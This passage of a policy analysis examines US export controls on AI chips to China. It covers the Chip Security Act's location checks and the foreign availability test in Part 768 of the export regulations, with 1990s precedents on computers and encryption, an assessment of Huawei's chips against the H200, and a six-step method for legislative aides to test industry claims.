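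Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes optional Nvidia software for checking where a chip is. According to The Decoder, the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Honest customers could use it to show that their chips are where they should be, but smugglers would not install it. As of mid-November 2026, Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that the technology to meet the Chip Security Act's requirements existed.

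The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check, though not necessarily this one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also listed on-site audits and periodic certifications by American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips. Newsroom America's November 2026 account includes the same three options. If the Commerce Department accepted certifications, it would again rely on the word of companies with a stake in the answer.

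The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports because it could detect diversion. Nvidia objects that hackers could exploit compulsory controls. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By December 9, the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

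### Testing the claim that China can buy the same thing elsewhere

Exporters often argue that a control is futile because foreign rivals sell the same product. US export rules contain a formal test of this argument, called a foreign availability assessment. The procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, which BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out. An item has to meet four criteria:

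- **Available in fact:** The country produces the item or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source:** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity:** There is enough of it to make the control ineffective. For countries such as China, that means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- **Comparable quality:** It has the characteristics specified in the control and is similar in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life.

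The company submits evidence, such as sales receipts, shipping documents, a sample of the foreign product or an independent laboratory's comparison. If BIS thinks the claim is plausible, it opens an assessment and gathers information from the Defense Department, the State Department and intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide.

If the item meets all four criteria, the government lifts the control or approves the license, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding for six months, or up to 18 months with an extension, while American officials try to persuade the supplier's government to cut off the supply. If they fail, BIS has to lift the control.

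This procedure has confirmed an industry claim. In July 2014, a trade association told BIS that China was making its own plasma etching tools, which cut fine patterns into chips. BIS staff visited a Chinese toolmaker and a factory that used a Chinese tool. The agency agreed with the association, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), and soon made it easier to export the tools for civilian use. But eCFR's *Regional stability* shows that by June 2026, the rules again required a license to send etching equipment to China.

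The newer rule classifies the restriction as a foreign policy measure, and Part 768 covers only national security controls. AI chips appear in the same foreign policy section, so Nvidia probably can't use the procedure to force a review. Congress has also weakened the principle behind the procedure. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that a 1988 amendment barred the government from maintaining national security controls on its own if the item was available abroad. The current U.S. Code says only that such controls "generally are less effective". A legislator can still use the four criteria as a checklist.

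### Computers and encryption in the 1990s

In January 1996, the Clinton administration loosened controls on high-performance computers. It relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The researchers concluded that American computers up to a certain speed were already so widespread that the government could not control them.

GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The study relied on market information from computer companies. It said the cost of preventing leaks had become intolerable but didn't estimate it. It also suggested that computers become difficult to track once companies have sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand of them, a threshold too vague to test.

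In a companion report, GAO applied the legal definition of foreign availability. It looked at competitors in Japan, Germany and Britain and asked American exporters about lost sales. The exporters reported losing none to foreign rivals in countries such as China, and only one foreign competitor, in Germany, was known to have sold fast computers there. China had announced a machine five times as fast as its earlier ones, but American officials had not confirmed it. GAO concluded that fast computers were not available to China from foreign sources without restriction.

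The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It had a point, since a buyer could also get computing power by linking many ordinary machines. GAO later criticized the government for considering only individual computers and ignoring such clusters (GAO's *Export Controls*). But the department was also defending a different claim, which the Stanford researchers had made, that American computers would leak out whatever the rules were. The legal test was whether foreigners sold a substitute. People still confuse these two claims. Smuggled Nvidia chips are evidence that the controls are leaking, but only chips such as Huawei's can show that China has an alternative.

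The industry's case was much stronger for encryption software, which scrambles data to keep it private. In 1999, a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The team judged the foreign products comparable in quality to American ones, on average. The government had exempted encryption from mandatory foreign availability reviews in 1996, but in January 2000 it greatly loosened the export controls.

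Software easily passes the quantity test because one foreign supplier can make unlimited copies, but AI chips have to be manufactured, so a foreign chip can exist and still be too scarce to pass.

### Huawei's chips as an illustration

The table applies the four criteria to the argument that export controls on Nvidia's H200 are futile because of Huawei.

| Criterion | Does Huawei's supply meet it? |
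|---|---|
| Available in fact | Yes, because Huawei makes chips in China, though some buyers wait more than a year |
| Non-US source | Yes, though Huawei has depended on imported parts that the controls now restrict |
| Comparable quality | Probably not, because its best chip has about half the H200's arithmetic speed |
| Sufficient quantity | Possibly for the military, but not for China's AI companies |

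Whether Huawei's output meets the quantity criterion depends on the control's purpose. If the purpose is to deny chips to China's military, Nvidia can reasonably argue that Huawei already supplies enough, because the military could get Huawei's chips first and might need only a small share of them. If the purpose is to slow Chinese AI in general, Huawei would have to supply the whole industry, and its output is far too small for that.

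Under Part 768, a company can also support its claim by showing that a country isn't trying to buy the item in the West. Chinese companies have bought licensed Nvidia chips, which weakens such a claim, though Beijing's limits on H200 imports support it somewhat.

### A procedure for a legislator's aide

Suppose a witness says that export controls are pointless because China can get its chips from Huawei. An aide could check the claim in six steps:

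1. **Restate the claim so that it could be false.** "In 2027, Huawei will supply Chinese companies with as much computing power as they would have bought from Nvidia" names a supplier, a quantity and a year. Ask the witness to accept or correct this wording.
2. **Ask for the test and the data.** Send a written question about where the figures come from, which chips they compare and what results the company left out. For a claim about models, ask how many tests it ran.
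3. **Find an independent figure.** Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output, and CAISI and Epoch AI measure models. Make sure that the figure covers the same thing on the same date, and find out whether its author also has a stake.
4. **Compare the company's filings.** See whether Nvidia tells investors that it is losing Chinese sales to Huawei, and whether it gives an amount.
5. **Note the interest.** Write down what the company gains if Congress believes the claim, and whether it would have said the same thing if Huawei were weak. If it would have, rely on the data from steps 2 to 4 and give the statement itself little weight.
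6. **Set a date to look back.** In early 2028, compare Huawei's 2027 output with the claim and publish the result. Decide now who will do this and what result would count as wrong.
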